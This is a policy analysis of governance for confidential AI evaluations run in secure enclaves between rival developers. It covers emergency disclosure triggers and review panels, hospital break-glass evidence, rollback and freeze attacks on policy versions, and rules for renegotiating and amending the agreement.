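Loss of access is the easiest penalty to impose, since A can stop inviting the evaluator. But A would be judging its own case, and it has a reason to punish justified warnings as well as false ones. Losing access also matters little to a rival that has already obtained the secret it wanted.

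A deposit, or bond, is easier to adjust. A neutral bank could hold the money and release it only on a panel's instructions. The amount is hard to set because a $5 million bond could ruin a small nonprofit, while a large developer might gladly pay it for a competitor's transcripts. The bond should therefore depend on who is using the channel, and B's should be much larger than an independent evaluator's.

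Public justification should be easier for an honest evaluator than for a dishonest one, because the honest one can give a more convincing explanation. The economist Susanne Lohmann attributes the harm an institution suffers from breaking a commitment to the reactions of the people watching, and calls this harm "audience costs". She notes that some breaches damage an institution's credibility while others pass almost unnoticed. A confidential evaluation has hardly any audience, and the evaluator can't publish the evidence that would justify a warning about a working attack. A small group of people who can see the evidence would have to stand in for the public.

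Reducing what a self-serving user can gain may be simpler. The ladder described earlier does this by keeping first alarms from B. Suppose this makes self-serving use worth between 0 and 1, instead of between 0 and 4. A price of 1 then deters all self-serving use, and an honest evaluator with one alarm still warns.

Someone also has to enforce the penalty for emergency disclosure. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, no outside authority does this. A country that uses the clause visibly penalises itself, and the institution only verifies this and informs the other countries, which punish it only if it fails to do so. A and B could copy this by requiring the evaluator to pay the deposit before the test, so that nobody has to pursue it for money afterwards. A harder problem is that only the evaluator may know how alarming the evidence looked. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private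 Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study a similar problem in trade agreements, where governments have private information about the pressures on them.

### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals have long experience with exceptions that people can invoke on their own judgement. A doctor may need the records of an unconscious patient who isn't listed as theirs in the computer system. Break-glass procedures cover such cases, usually by requiring staff to give a reason and recording each override for later review.

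Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. They found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was enormous, and many of the recorded reasons were standard menu choices or uninformative. Checking it for misuse therefore wasn't feasible, and no one could tell from it how many overrides were improper.

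Later figures separate two kinds of override. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, reports data that Røstad collected at eight hospitals over one month. Staff used a general override 54,096 times, accounting for 17% of all record views. This override was meant for legitimate work that the access rules did not cover. Staff used true emergency access 67 times, or about once for every 800 general overrides.

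This looks like what Rosendorff and Milner predict about exceptions that are easy to use. Norwegian systems commonly make emergency access more difficult, for instance by requiring the password again, opening only part of the record at a time and setting a time limit. But real emergencies are also rarer than gaps in the access rules, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference was due to the added difficulty. Hystad reports that at another Norwegian hospital, a third of the most frequent users of the general override didn't consciously choose which reason to give.

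*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, compares a large hospital in Porto, Portugal, before and after a change in access controls. By law, only certain staff may freely read genetic reports. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning about the law and possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue.

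Over the next 44 months, unauthorised staff made 5,608 attempts to view reports. They went ahead in 3,071 (55%) and gave up in 2,537 (45%). Successful unauthorised views still rose from about 47 a month before the warning to about 70 a month after it, but the number of reports had nearly tripled, so the increase doesn't mean the warning failed.

The reasons staff gave were less encouraging. Staff who went ahead chose "urgency" from the menu in 40% of cases. One of the three heaviest users chose it for 134 of 137 views. Another claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times, and the third typed the same explanation 124 times. All three may well have been honest doctors doing repetitive work. In about half of the typed explanations, the writer claimed to be the patient's doctor and to have ordered the test, which suggests that the rule excluded people who needed the reports. The logs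 don't show which reasons were true, or whether the people who gave up needed the report.

Overuse occurs with computerised medicine cabinets as well as patient records. According to *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review, many studies found that staff overrode the cabinets' checks unnecessarily often. Suggested causes include confusing rules, poor training and queues.

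Norway also shows how later review can be neglected. Under its health-sector guidance, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, organisations should record a justification for each emergency access and follow up every case as a deviation from normal rules. But when the auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts, it found no systematic checks on staff access to records. In two of them, employees had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, so the access log could show the wrong person.

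Software can narrow the search for misuse. Hystad describes a trial in Oslo in which a program compared about 7.3 million record views with eight suspicious patterns. It gave 150 views an especially high score, and managers followed up 29 of them. The workload can therefore be manageable, but the figures don't measure how much misuse the program missed.

An AI evaluation is much smaller than a hospital. If A and B run 20 tests a year and the program flags about one run in 15, a panel can read the whole record of every alarm. The Norwegian and Portuguese experience is more relevant when the ordinary rules don't fit ordinary work. If the evaluator needs the emergency channel every month to report the same harmless fault in the test, the routine output schema should include that fault.

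### Forged emergencies

The consequences of invoking emergency disclosure don't deter someone who can make another person bear them. Criminals have exploited this with emergency data requests, which police send to technology companies when they need a user's information too urgently to wait for the usual review.

In March 2022, Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, described how hackers break into email accounts or websites belonging to police and government bodies, then use them to request customer data. The request comes from a real official address, and any blame falls first on the official whose account the hackers stole.

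The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were discussing these requests and selling stolen accounts more often. In August 2023 one criminal offered lessons in making them for $100. In March 2024 another claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Some forgers wrote that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered at once.

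PayPal refused a forged request that cited a supposed child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, check that the cited laws fit the country the request comes from, and contact the authority named as the sender if they are suspicious.

The warning doesn't give the number of forged requests that companies received or the number that succeeded, and criminals advertising a service have a reason to exaggerate. Companies' transparency reports count the requests that companies receive and answer, but they can't settle this either, because a company that falls for a forgery counts it as genuine.

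A and B can prevent much of this by preparing before the test. The enclave can sign its own alarms, and each recipient can check the signature against a key listed in the policy. Requests from people are easier to fake. If someone claiming to work for the government AI institute asks for A's transcript, the key holders should call a number listed in the policy rather than any number in the message. They should also require approval from two people using separate devices, since a stolen key produces valid signatures. The call might take ten minutes, a small delay even for a serious attack on server software.

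### Review after each use

A panel can judge an alarm fairly only if it knows what the evaluator knew at the time. The ledger described earlier can record what left the enclave and who received it. For decisions made by people, it should also record who decided, which part of the trigger they relied on, what evidence they had seen, and which checks they had made or skipped. The people who made the decisions should not be able to edit these entries later.

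The evaluator shouldn't have to justify a warning in full before sending it. It could record its reason in three sentences at the time and submit a full justification within 72 hours. The short entry stops it from inventing a better reason afterwards, and the 72 hours give it time to explain the evidence properly. A menu with an option called "urgent" would be nearly useless, judging by the records from Porto. The panel could then have 30 days to decide, with no further tests under the policy until it does.

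If B is the evaluator, A and B can fairly appoint one panel member each and let those two choose a chair. If the evaluator is a third party, both developers have an interest in discouraging warnings, because B's model is next to be tested. In that case, the developers could jointly choose one member and the evaluator another, with an outside body naming the chair. The parties should have the panel in place before the test and pay it in advance. Nobody on the panel should work for any of the parties or have received the disclosure.

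The panel would read the transcript in confidence and publish only its finding and the reasons it can safely give. The table shows one possible set of findings.

| Finding | What the panel has to establish | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justified warning | The evidence at the time met the trigger, and the danger was real | Deposit returned; A can't end the contract because of the warning |
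| Honest false alarm | The danger wasn't real, but the evaluator made the checks it had time for | Deposit returned; a shared fund compensates A |
| Reckless alarm | The evaluator skipped an easy check or sent more than the policy allowed | Half the deposit lost; a second person must approve its next alarm |
| Self-serving alarm | The evaluator knew there was no emergency | Whole deposit lost; exclusion from later tests |
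| Wrongful silence | The evaluator saw evidence of a real danger that met the trigger, and told nobody | Half the deposit lost |

An evaluator can easily check the server attack by running the code against a clean copy of the software. If it had an hour to do this but issued a warning without running the test, it would be reckless if the code turned out not to work. Warning without the test would be reasonable if customers were already using the attack and the test would have taken two days.

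The shared fund works like the compensation countries owe under trade rules, except that A and B both pay in beforehand. A receives some payment for its exposed secrets, and an honest evaluator doesn't bear the cost.

Wrongful silence is the hardest finding for the panel to make, because an evaluator that says nothing leaves no disclosure to review. The panel can catch some cases by checking the transcripts that the program flagged and a person then dismissed. But if the program flagged nothing and the evaluator kept quiet about something it noticed itself, the panel will probably never find out.

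### Penalties and good-faith warnings

An evaluator with a real concern may stay silent because it fears that the panel will misjudge its case. Surveys of hospital staff give some reason to take this seriously. Hystad cites one in which 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record it. In other research, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they professionally needed. Both figures rely on people's recollections, and the questions differed. But these staff were avoiding a mere record of legitimate work, so a possible fine would presumably deter more people.

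Punishing every false alarm would be a mistake, because most first alarms are false even when everybody behaves perfectly. The panel has to judge the decision on the evidence available at the time, which is difficult once its members know that nothing was wrong. It could ask one expert who hasn't been told the outcome to read the original evidence and say what they would have done.

This works even if the panel makes mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose it catches 80% of self-serving alarms and wrongly punishes 10% of honest false ones. A deposit of 3.75 costs self-serving users 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 on average, which still deters three quarters of them. An honest evaluator with one alarm expects to lose only 0.73 × 0.1 × 3.75, or about 0.27, for a warning worth 2.7. If the panel punished every honest false alarm, the expected loss would be about 2.7, and the honest evaluator would gain nothing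 by speaking.

Averages won't reassure a researcher who could lose her job over a single mistake, so the evaluating organisation should provide the deposit and promise not to recover it from her unless she acted in bad faith. This would protect her from the channel's own penalties but wouldn't give her legal immunity. She could also call an on-duty adviser from outside the panel before using the channel. If the adviser agreed that the evidence met the trigger, the panel couldn't later call the warning reckless unless she had misled the adviser.

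A penalty for silence, like a legal duty to warn, gives an evaluator that cares only about money a reason to speak. Suppose the penalties for recklessness and wrongful silence are equal, the panel catches half of wrongful silences, and it mistakes 10% of honest false alarms for reckless ones. If p is the chance that the danger is real, even this evaluator warns whenever

0.5p > 0.1(1 − p),

which means p above about 17%. This happens to be the point at which a private warning to the maintainers was worth its cost in the earlier example. If the panel caught only one wrongful silence in 20, the threshold would rise to about 67%, and the evaluator would ignore a single alarm.

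## Policy versions and expiry dates

A panel reviewing an alarm has to know which trigger applied to the run. This is harder to determine once A and B start changing their release policy. Suppose that by May they and the evaluator have signed two versions.

| | Version 1 (from January) | Version 2 (from April) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fields that everyone receives | Biology result, score band, run hash | The same, plus "working attack found" |
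| What the evaluator may read | A random 1% of the transcripts | No transcripts |

Both A and the evaluator might gain from running a May test under version 1. A would avoid the field for attacks, and a nosy evaluator could read some of A's transcripts.

### Tying a run to one version

Google and AVERI agreed on the setup of the Gemini pilot before the run, although AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. Trask and colleagues don't describe numbered policies or expiry dates, and a single pilot hardly needs them. A and B run 20 tests a year and would probably want to automate their approval. They could do so with standard techniques, though nobody seems to have tried this combination in an AI evaluation:

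1. The parties write the policy as one file, including its version number, start date, expiry date and the hash of the previous version. They hash the file, and each of them signs the hash, so nobody can change a date later without invalidating the signatures.
2. They build the file into the enclave's software. The attestation then covers the policy as well as the code.
3. A encrypts its weights and the evaluator encrypts its questions. Each runs a key server, a computer of its own that sends the decryption key only to an enclave whose attestation matches version 2. An enclave running version 1 gets no keys, so it has nothing to test.
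4. The enclave adds the version number and the policy's hash to the result and signs the whole message.

Everyone knows the version number before the run, so it carries no information about A's model. The panel can use it to find the right policy text months later.

If the policy is built into the software, every policy change requires rebuilding the software. The enclave could instead load the policy when it starts and put the policy's hash in the attestation report. The enclave in the Gemini pilot already put a fresh public key in the report, so this would be a small addition.

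*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes a working system that releases keys this way. One of the system's first users was a machine-learning company whose customers ran its software on their own data. The company wanted to hide its code from customers, who wanted to keep their data from the company. In the system, a policy lists the hashes of the programs that may receive each secret, and a board of the parties approves changes to the policy.

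The hash identifies the text but doesn't show that the program follows it. If the policy gives A 24 hours to appeal but the code allows only 12, the attestation still succeeds. The parties have to compare the text with the code before they sign.

### Rollback and freeze attacks

In a rollback attack, someone presents an old version as the current one. The signatures on version 1 are still genuine in April. If A's key server checks only the signatures, the evaluator can start an enclave with version 1, collect A's key and read 1% of the transcripts.

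In a freeze attack, someone prevents another party from learning that a newer version exists. Suppose version 3 adds the emergency menu of 16 codes. If A runs the website that distributes policies, it can keep offering version 2 to the evaluator's key server, which then approves runs without an emergency channel. The evaluator's managers know about version 3 because they signed it, but their server hasn't received it.

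The last party to sign a new version can also withhold it from the others. Suppose A and the evaluator sign version 3 and send it to B for the last signature. B can sign it, keep the only complete copy, and later either produce version 3 or carry on with version 2, whichever suits it once it knows more. A simple remedy is a rule that a draft lapses unless every party has a complete copy within, say, three days.

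### What software updates can teach

Companies that distribute software face the same two attacks. An attacker who can make a computer install last year's version can exploit flaws that the company has since repaired. The Update Framework, begun in 2009, is a public specification for preventing these attacks, mainly through version numbers that only increase, expiry dates and signatures from several keys.

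A computer that follows the specification records the version numbers it has accepted and rejects lower ones. The rule is stricter for the root file, which lists the trusted keys. Each new version must be exactly one higher than the last, so a computer going from version 2 to version 5 has to fetch and check versions 3 and 4 first. Without this stricter rule, an attacker who briefly got hold of the keys could issue version 1,000,000, and computers would then reject every later genuine version as a rollback. A and B should copy the strict rule, since they will have few versions to check.

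Each new root file also needs enough signatures from the keys listed in the old file and enough from those listed in the new one. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs at least two from the old list and three from the new. A thief with one key therefore can't take over, and someone who has missed several versions can still check each one in turn, starting from one they trust. This would help A and B when one of them has to replace a stolen signing key.

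Rising version numbers don't stop a freeze, because a computer that never receives version 3 will keep accepting version 2. Expiry dates limit how long the freeze can last. The Update Framework's *Security* gives the principle that trust should expire if nobody renews it. But if version 2 is valid for a year, a freeze could last almost a year. The specification handles this with a small timestamp file that leads to a list of the latest versions, and an automated process re-signs the file frequently. A, B and the evaluator could each sign a statement every day, valid for 48 hours, that version 2 is current. A key server that required all three statements would be out of date for at most two days, and the policy could still be valid for a year.

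A dishonest distributor could also show A one list of versions and the evaluator another. Operators of public logs guard against this by having outside witnesses check that the log only grows and countersign its current state, as transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) explains. The government AI institute could be the witness for A and B.

These checks are easy to get wrong. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in go-tuf, a program that implements the framework. For most new files, go-tuf compared the version number with zero instead of with the versions it had already accepted, so the check always passed. A less obvious mistake would be to delete the record of a version once it expires. VMware describes a test that an expired file still sets the minimum version for later ones. If A's key server deleted its record of version 2 on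 the day that version expired, it would accept version 1 again (unless version 1 had an expiry date of its own).

If version 3 turns out to leak transcripts, A and B might want to go back to version 2 until they have fixed version 3. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, point out that earlier systems treat every return to an old state as an attack. Their system allows authorised returns, records who made them and why, and can mark particular versions as ineligible. A and B change their policy so rarely that they could reissue the text of version 2 as version 4, with a new date and new signatures. Version 4 should contain the list of banned versions. If the list were a separate file, an attacker could present an older copy from before the ban on version 3.

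### Why an enclave can't know the latest version

All of this requires a computer that remembers the last version it accepted. An enclave can't do this by itself, because the chip destroys the key to the enclave's memory when the enclave stops. The enclave can save an encrypted note, such as "current version: 2", on the host's disk. The host can't read or alter the note, but it can keep a copy of the March note, which names version 1, and put it back in May.

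*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that a restarted enclave can't distinguish the restoration of an old disk from an ordinary crash. Its example is a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN and stores the count on disk. An attacker makes ten guesses, crashes the enclave, restores the old disk and gets ten more. A host could get around a limit on the number of tests in the same way.

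This weakness matters for an enclave that holds secrets without supervision, such as the second enclave that would keep A's transcript for the key holders. It matters little for ordinary runs if A's key server is on A's own premises, since A controls that disk.

The usual solution is a hardware counter that can only go up. The enclave raises the counter whenever it saves a note, writes the new number in the note, and checks that number against the counter after a restart. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) tested the counters that came with an early type of Intel enclave. Raising one took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and about a million writes wore out the memory. These limits don't matter for a policy that changes twice a year. But removing a battery from the machine or reinstalling Intel's software deleted the counters, and a dishonest host could easily do either.

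According to Burke and colleagues, most recent enclaves, including Intel's TDX, have no trusted counter. The Gemini pilot ran on TDX, so a similar arrangement would need a separate device or service to provide one.

Counters can also cause false alarms. If the machine crashes after the enclave increments the counter but before it saves the note, the numbers won't match, which looks like tampering by the host, according to *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017). A review panel therefore shouldn't treat a mismatch as proof of bad faith.

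Matetic and colleagues' alternative, ROTE, stores the counter in enclaves on several other machines. To cope with f compromised machines and u unreachable ones, the group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines. With one of each, this is four, so A, B, the evaluator and the institute could host one each. The enclave stores every new number on at least three of the four, and asks at least three after a restart. Any two sets of three share at least two machines. At most one of these is compromised, so at least one honest machine reports the latest number. On a local network, an update took one or two milliseconds. An attacker would have to reset the whole group to its initial state, which is difficult when rivals host the machines.

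Nimble, a later system, also copies data to other machines, so that a program can recover its latest state as well as detect an old one. Chu and colleagues criticise it because programmers have to adapt their software to it. Their own system needs no such changes and was 208 times as fast for programs that write a lot of data. These drawbacks of Nimble matter less to A and B than they would to a bank, because A and B have to protect only a version number and a few keys. They also don't need to recover the policy itself, since each has a signed copy of version 2 and can send it again.

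### Why an enclave can't know the time

An enclave can enforce an expiry date only if it has the correct time, which it normally gets from its host. The host could set the clock back so that an expired policy seems valid, or forward so that A's 24 hours to object seem to have passed after ten minutes.

A trusted outside server can give the enclave the time by signing it together with a random number the enclave has just sent. But the host carries the messages and can delay the reply, so a reply that gives the time as noon proves only that it is noon or later. The enclave can therefore confirm that a policy has expired, but never that one is still valid. This is good enough for A's 24 hours, because the host can lengthen the period but not shorten it. If A is the host, though, it could delay disclosure indefinitely by holding back the replies, which is another reason to let someone else host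 the enclave.

The parties should rely on the key servers to enforce expiry, since the servers have their own clocks. When version 2 expires, A's server stops sending A's key, even if the enclave has the wrong time.

Some runs will start just before a policy expires. The Update Framework records the time once, when an update begins, and uses it for every expiry check in that update, so that a file doesn't expire halfway through. Similarly, A and B could let the version in force when a run starts govern everything that follows from the run, including appeals and warnings. Otherwise, if version 3 expired at midnight on a Friday, A could cancel an alarm raised that afternoon by waiting until Saturday.

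### What happens after a policy expires

The Update Framework lets each software maker decide what to do when a file has expired. The decision is easy for most computers because they can skip the update and keep using their current software, but A and B have no such neutral option.

Suppose version 2 expires on 30 June, before anyone has signed version 3. B wants version 3 to include the emergency menu and A doesn't. A plans to test its next model in July and release it in August.

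| Default after expiry | What happens to A's July test | Who benefits from delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further runs | Nobody tests the model | A, if it may release an untested model; otherwise B |
| Version 2 continues for 30 days | The test covers attacks but has no emergency menu | A |
| A minimal schema of biology result and run hash | The server attack stays hidden | A, even more than under version 2 |

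Stopping all runs is the easiest default to enforce. Gregor and colleagues similarly limit how long their system's certificates last, so that operators have to upgrade in time. Between rivals, this default gives a lot of power to whichever side needs the test less. If A has promised its customers or a regulator that it won't release untested models, B can hold up the release just by not signing. Without such a promise, A can avoid the test by refusing to sign.

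Letting the old rules continue for a short period works well when the delay is innocent, for example because a lawyer is on holiday. But it favours whoever prefers the old rules, in this case A. The extension should happen only once, or A could keep version 2 forever by never agreeing to anything else. Extending a version with a known flaw, such as a leak, would also be a mistake.

A minimal schema protects only secrets. It carries 1 bit about the model, while version 2 can carry 4 (the biology result, score band and attack field), so an owner who suspects that its model can write attacks would be happy to let negotiations fail. A better minimum would drop the score band, which is mainly of commercial interest, and keep the two fields that report danger. It would carry 2 bits, and B would still learn of the server attack.

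B's model will be tested next, so the same defaults will later favour B. The advantage may roughly even out over many tests, but a company with a release in August may not care. In most cases, the best choice is probably a single 30-day extension followed by the two danger fields, since neither side can then avoid the most important tests by waiting.

### When secrecy expires

The duty to keep earlier results confidential should continue after permission to run tests ends. If version 2 had a single expiry date, the evaluator could argue on 1 July that it was free to publish A's score band. The policy therefore needs separate dates for secrecy, depending on the information. A's score band will probably be of little commercial interest after two years. The evaluator's questions should stay secret until it stops using them, and the attack code until most users have installed the repair. Instructions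 for making a pathogen should stay secret indefinitely.

The parties can enforce the end of permission in code, because every new run needs new keys. They can't enforce it for results B has already read, because B can copy "band 4" in a second, nobody can check that B has deleted every copy, and its staff would remember the result anyway. An amendment can therefore remove the score band only from future runs. If the evaluator finds that its answer key was broken, it can sign a notice withdrawing the result, and B should then stop relying on it, but B may already have rushed out its own model in response to the result.

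The parties have more control over material that the enclave has saved but nobody has opened. If opening A's transcript takes any three of five key holders acting together, and three of them destroy their parts of the key, the other two can never open it. A still has to trust that the three who destroyed their parts kept no copies.

Old software can reopen saved material too. An enclave can encrypt data so that only the same program on the same chip can decrypt it. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes an attack in which someone reinstalls an outdated program to regain access to the data that program saved. If version 1 encrypted its saved transcripts this way, a host that can restart version 1 could still decrypt them after it expires. The decryption key should instead come from a server that refuses expired versions.

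A will want the key holders to destroy the transcript early. If criminals begin using a similar attack a year later, the institute may want to check whether A's model could have been the source, which it can't do without the transcript. Destroying a transcript is as irreversible as releasing one, so the parties should agree on a destruction date before the test, when neither knows what the transcript will contain.

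## Amending a release policy by agreement

Most amendments, like a destruction date, are easiest to agree on fairly before a test, when neither side knows whom they will help. Suppose the enclave sorts raw scores into bands, with band 4 starting at 60. Before a test, A and B can discuss whether 60 or 65 better marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. Once a test has put A's model in band 4, A will argue for 65 and B for 60, and neither will have much reason to believe the other.

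Most of this is avoided if an amendment applies only to runs that start after every party has signed it. The enclave already ties each run to one policy version, so the rule is easy to enforce.

### The timing rule in the running example

Suppose A's model writes its server attack in February, under version 1, and the evaluator finds it in the sampled transcripts. The "working attack found" field in version 2 will report a similar attack in May, but it doesn't cover the February run. B still has only "pass", band 1 and a hash for that run, and anyone who wants to warn the software's maintainers needs an emergency channel.

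This is hard on the people whose servers are at risk. But A submitted its model on the understanding that only three fields would leave the enclave. If the parties could release a fourth two months later, model owners could no longer rely on a short schema to limit what is disclosed.

The rule does allow the evaluator to test the February model again under version 2, if A agrees. A hash of the weights would show that A hasn't retrained it. The attack might not reappear, because the model wrote it without being asked the first time. If the model writes such an attack in a fifth of its runs, ten new runs have about an 89% chance of producing at least one.

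The rule also has gaps. If an evaluator proposes a cyberattack field a week after testing A's model, it nearly reveals what it found, so the parties should accept proposals only on fixed dates, such as each January and July. A could also support a stricter field after its own model has been tested, knowing that B's model will face it first. It would be fairer for an amendment to take effect at the start of the next full round, so that the evaluator tests both models under the same version.

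Private testing is harder to deal with. A may know that its next model writes attacks before the official run starts. A long notice period helps because neither company knows much about a model it hasn't trained yet.

### Releasing an old result by consent

The parties might still want to release something from the February run. If the enclave saved an encrypted transcript, A and the evaluator could agree to open it. Opening it would break no promise to either of them, because the transcript contains only A's outputs and the evaluator's questions. B might still object, because it could later face the same request about its own model.

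A may refuse, and the evaluator then has to decide what the refusal means. Suppose the program flagged the run, so the chance of a real danger is 27%, and A knows what the program found. Suppose also that owners refuse 80% of requests when the danger is real, and 30% when it isn't, because transcripts contain trade secrets. These rates are invented. After a refusal, the chance that the danger is real is

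(0.27 × 0.8) / (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.3) ≈ 50%.

In the earlier example, the evaluator needed a chance of about 67% to justify sending the transcript to several organisations, so a refusal alone wouldn't be enough. A's refusal is even weaker evidence if A doesn't know what the program found. If an owner refuses equally often in both cases, its refusal leaves the chance at 27%.

The policy should state that a refusal to amend it never counts towards triggering the emergency channel. If an evaluator could treat refusal as a trigger, A would have no real choice, and every later owner would know that consent was a formality.

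If the evaluator makes requests only after alarms, each request also reveals to anyone who hears of it that there was an alarm. The evaluator could also make requests after a random tenth of the runs that raised no alarm. At the rates assumed earlier, only about 42% of requests would then follow an alarm.

### How expected renegotiation weakens the first promise

Each time an owner gives in to such a request, the next owner has more reason to expect one. Economists have studied what happens when people sign a contract knowing that they may rewrite it. The two best-known models concern ordinary business deals, so they apply here only by analogy.

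Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) models a buyer and a seller who both invest in a deal before they know what it will be worth. They can't write terms for every possibility, and nobody can stop them from agreeing on new terms later. Each expects to share the return on its own investment with the other, so both tend to invest too little.

A faces this problem when it adapts its software to the enclave, which was a large engineering job in the Gemini pilot. Suppose the work costs $3 million and a finished evaluation is worth $4 million to A. Once A has spent the money, B can refuse to continue unless A accepts another output field, which would expose secrets worth $2 million. A will probably accept, because the evaluation is still worth $2 million to it, but it will have lost $1 million overall. If A foresees this, it won't start the work, even though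 the original agreement would have benefited it.

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (1990) models an employer who promises a bonus for good results so that an employee will work hard. Once the employee has done the work, but before the results arrive, the bonus only exposes the employee to luck. Both sides would then prefer a fixed salary, which the employer can set slightly below the average pay under the bonus. But an employee who expects this switch has no reason to work hard, so in the model the employer gets hard work at most some of the time.

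Suppose A, a model's owner, agrees with B not to release the model for 60 days if an evaluation finds that it can write a working attack. This gives A a reason to build safeguards beforehand. After A has submitted the model, but before anyone knows the result, A could offer B a favour in return for dropping the clause. Both might gain, but an owner that expects such a deal will spend less on safeguards.

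An amendment isn't trustworthy just because nobody knows the evaluation result yet. The parties also have to agree to it before the decisions that the rule is supposed to influence, including decisions about training the model. The notice period for clauses with serious consequences should probably be as long as it takes to train a model, though a month may be enough for a field that only adds information.

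Courts generally let people replace a contract if everyone who signed it agrees. An enclave can prevent this in a way courts can't, because once it has wiped itself, the parties can't release the transcript even if they all agree to. This makes the original promise very strong but inflexible. A compromise is to keep the transcript but require that any change to the release policy have the consent of someone who gains nothing from a deal between A and B, such as the government AI institute.

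### When planned reviews help

Renegotiation can be useful, so a permanent release policy isn't always best. *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001), explains why states often choose agreements that aren't permanent. In its model, states don't know at first how an agreement will divide its benefits. They learn this from experience and can then renegotiate to take account of it. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan a renegotiation.

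A planned review can keep both parties in an agreement, as an invented example shows. A policy is worth 8 a year to A and B together, but they don't know whether A will get 9 and B −1, or the reverse. If the policy is permanent, whoever gets −1 will want to leave, and they will lose the joint gain of 8. If they have planned a review after one year, that party can accept one bad year because it expects about 4 in each later year.

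Koremenos studies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in detail. States without nuclear weapons were giving up the right to acquire them without knowing how well the bargain would serve them. The treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members would either extend it for fixed periods or make it permanent. They made it permanent in 1995. The planned review evidently didn't destroy the treaty, and may have persuaded some states to join. But this is one case, and Koremenos's model mainly explains why states write such clauses. It doesn't measure whether treaties with planned reviews last longer than similar treaties without them.

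Her model also gives a reason not to review too often. When outcomes vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which she calls "noise", the parties learn little from experience and a review is less useful. A and B would have this problem with their emergency trigger. At 20 runs a year and the rates assumed earlier, they would see about 1.3 first alarms a year, most of them false, and one real emergency every two and a half years. After a year they would know whether the score bands were useful or the answer key was broken, but almost nothing about whether the trigger was set correctly. They could reasonably review the fields every year and the trigger every three or four.

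States also seem to learn from disputes. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* finds that states are more likely to renegotiate treaties protecting foreign investors after investors have brought cases against those states, because the states learn from the cases what the terms mean in practice. A and B would learn similarly from the review panel's decisions, but after a recent decision each would also know which changes would help it. They could collect the lessons as they arise, discuss them on the fixed date, and apply any changes from the next full round.

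### Who has to agree

Requiring every party to agree protects secrets best, but it lets one party block a change until it gets a favour. Suppose the five key holders from the emergency channel also vote on amendments, and each independently supports a useful change 80% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time. If three or five votes are required, the chances of an amendment passing are then the same as those for opening a transcript. Requiring four votes gives chances in between.

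| Votes needed | Useful changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% | One voter blocks everything |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% | Four voters expose the fifth's secrets |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% | A bare majority rewrites the agreement |

If amendments need four of five votes, the other four parties could vote to obtain A's transcripts over A's objection. A might never join under that rule, since access to its transcripts is what it cares about most. The parties could instead require A's consent for any change that reveals more about A's model, B's consent for any change that reveals more about B's, and four votes for all other changes.

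The parties could let a named engineer make minor technical changes without a vote, such as updating the list of people who receive alarms when a software project replaces its security contact. The engineer would tell everyone about the change and make it after ten days unless someone objected. However, an important change can look technical. Moving the boundary of band 4 from 60 to 65 alters one number in a file, but it could also move A's model out of the most dangerous category. The policy should therefore list what the engineer may change and require a vote on everything else.

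*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* offers a little evidence on how organisations respond to making decisions by agreement in AI evaluations. It is a designer's account of work at OpenMined, based on interviews and workshops with AI companies, auditors, researchers and policy advisers between 2021 and 2023. The designer built prototypes in which each party could see, discuss, vote on and veto a proposed computation. Most of the friction came from the work of governing the process and from confusion about how the policy would be enforced, with less from the computing. The account gives no figures, and the votes concerned individual computations rather than policy amendments, but amendments would presumably cause similar confusion.

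### Voting on code in Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) can run such votes. It is a general system for services that run in enclaves and that several organisations govern together, but nobody seems to have used it to amend a release policy for AI evaluations.

The members write their voting rules into a short program called the constitution. Microsoft's *Governance* explains that the constitution lists the actions members may propose. One function checks that a proposal is well formed, another decides from the votes whether it passes, and a third carries it out. In a network of four equal members with a strict majority rule, a proposal needs three votes. Microsoft also supplies a constitution that gives each member a veto, and one that lets an "operating member" add machines and install new code.

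According to Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal*, any member can make a proposal, and each member can vote on it once. Each ballot is code that the system runs again whenever a new vote arrives, so its result can reflect changes since the member cast it. When a proposal passes, the system carries it out and records the result in a ledger. Members sign their requests, and the ledger records all votes in plain text.

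For A and B, this record would show who approved version 2 and when, so they could tell whether a run started before or after the amendment. It would also solve the problem of the last signer keeping the only complete copy, because the system applies a proposal as soon as it has enough votes.

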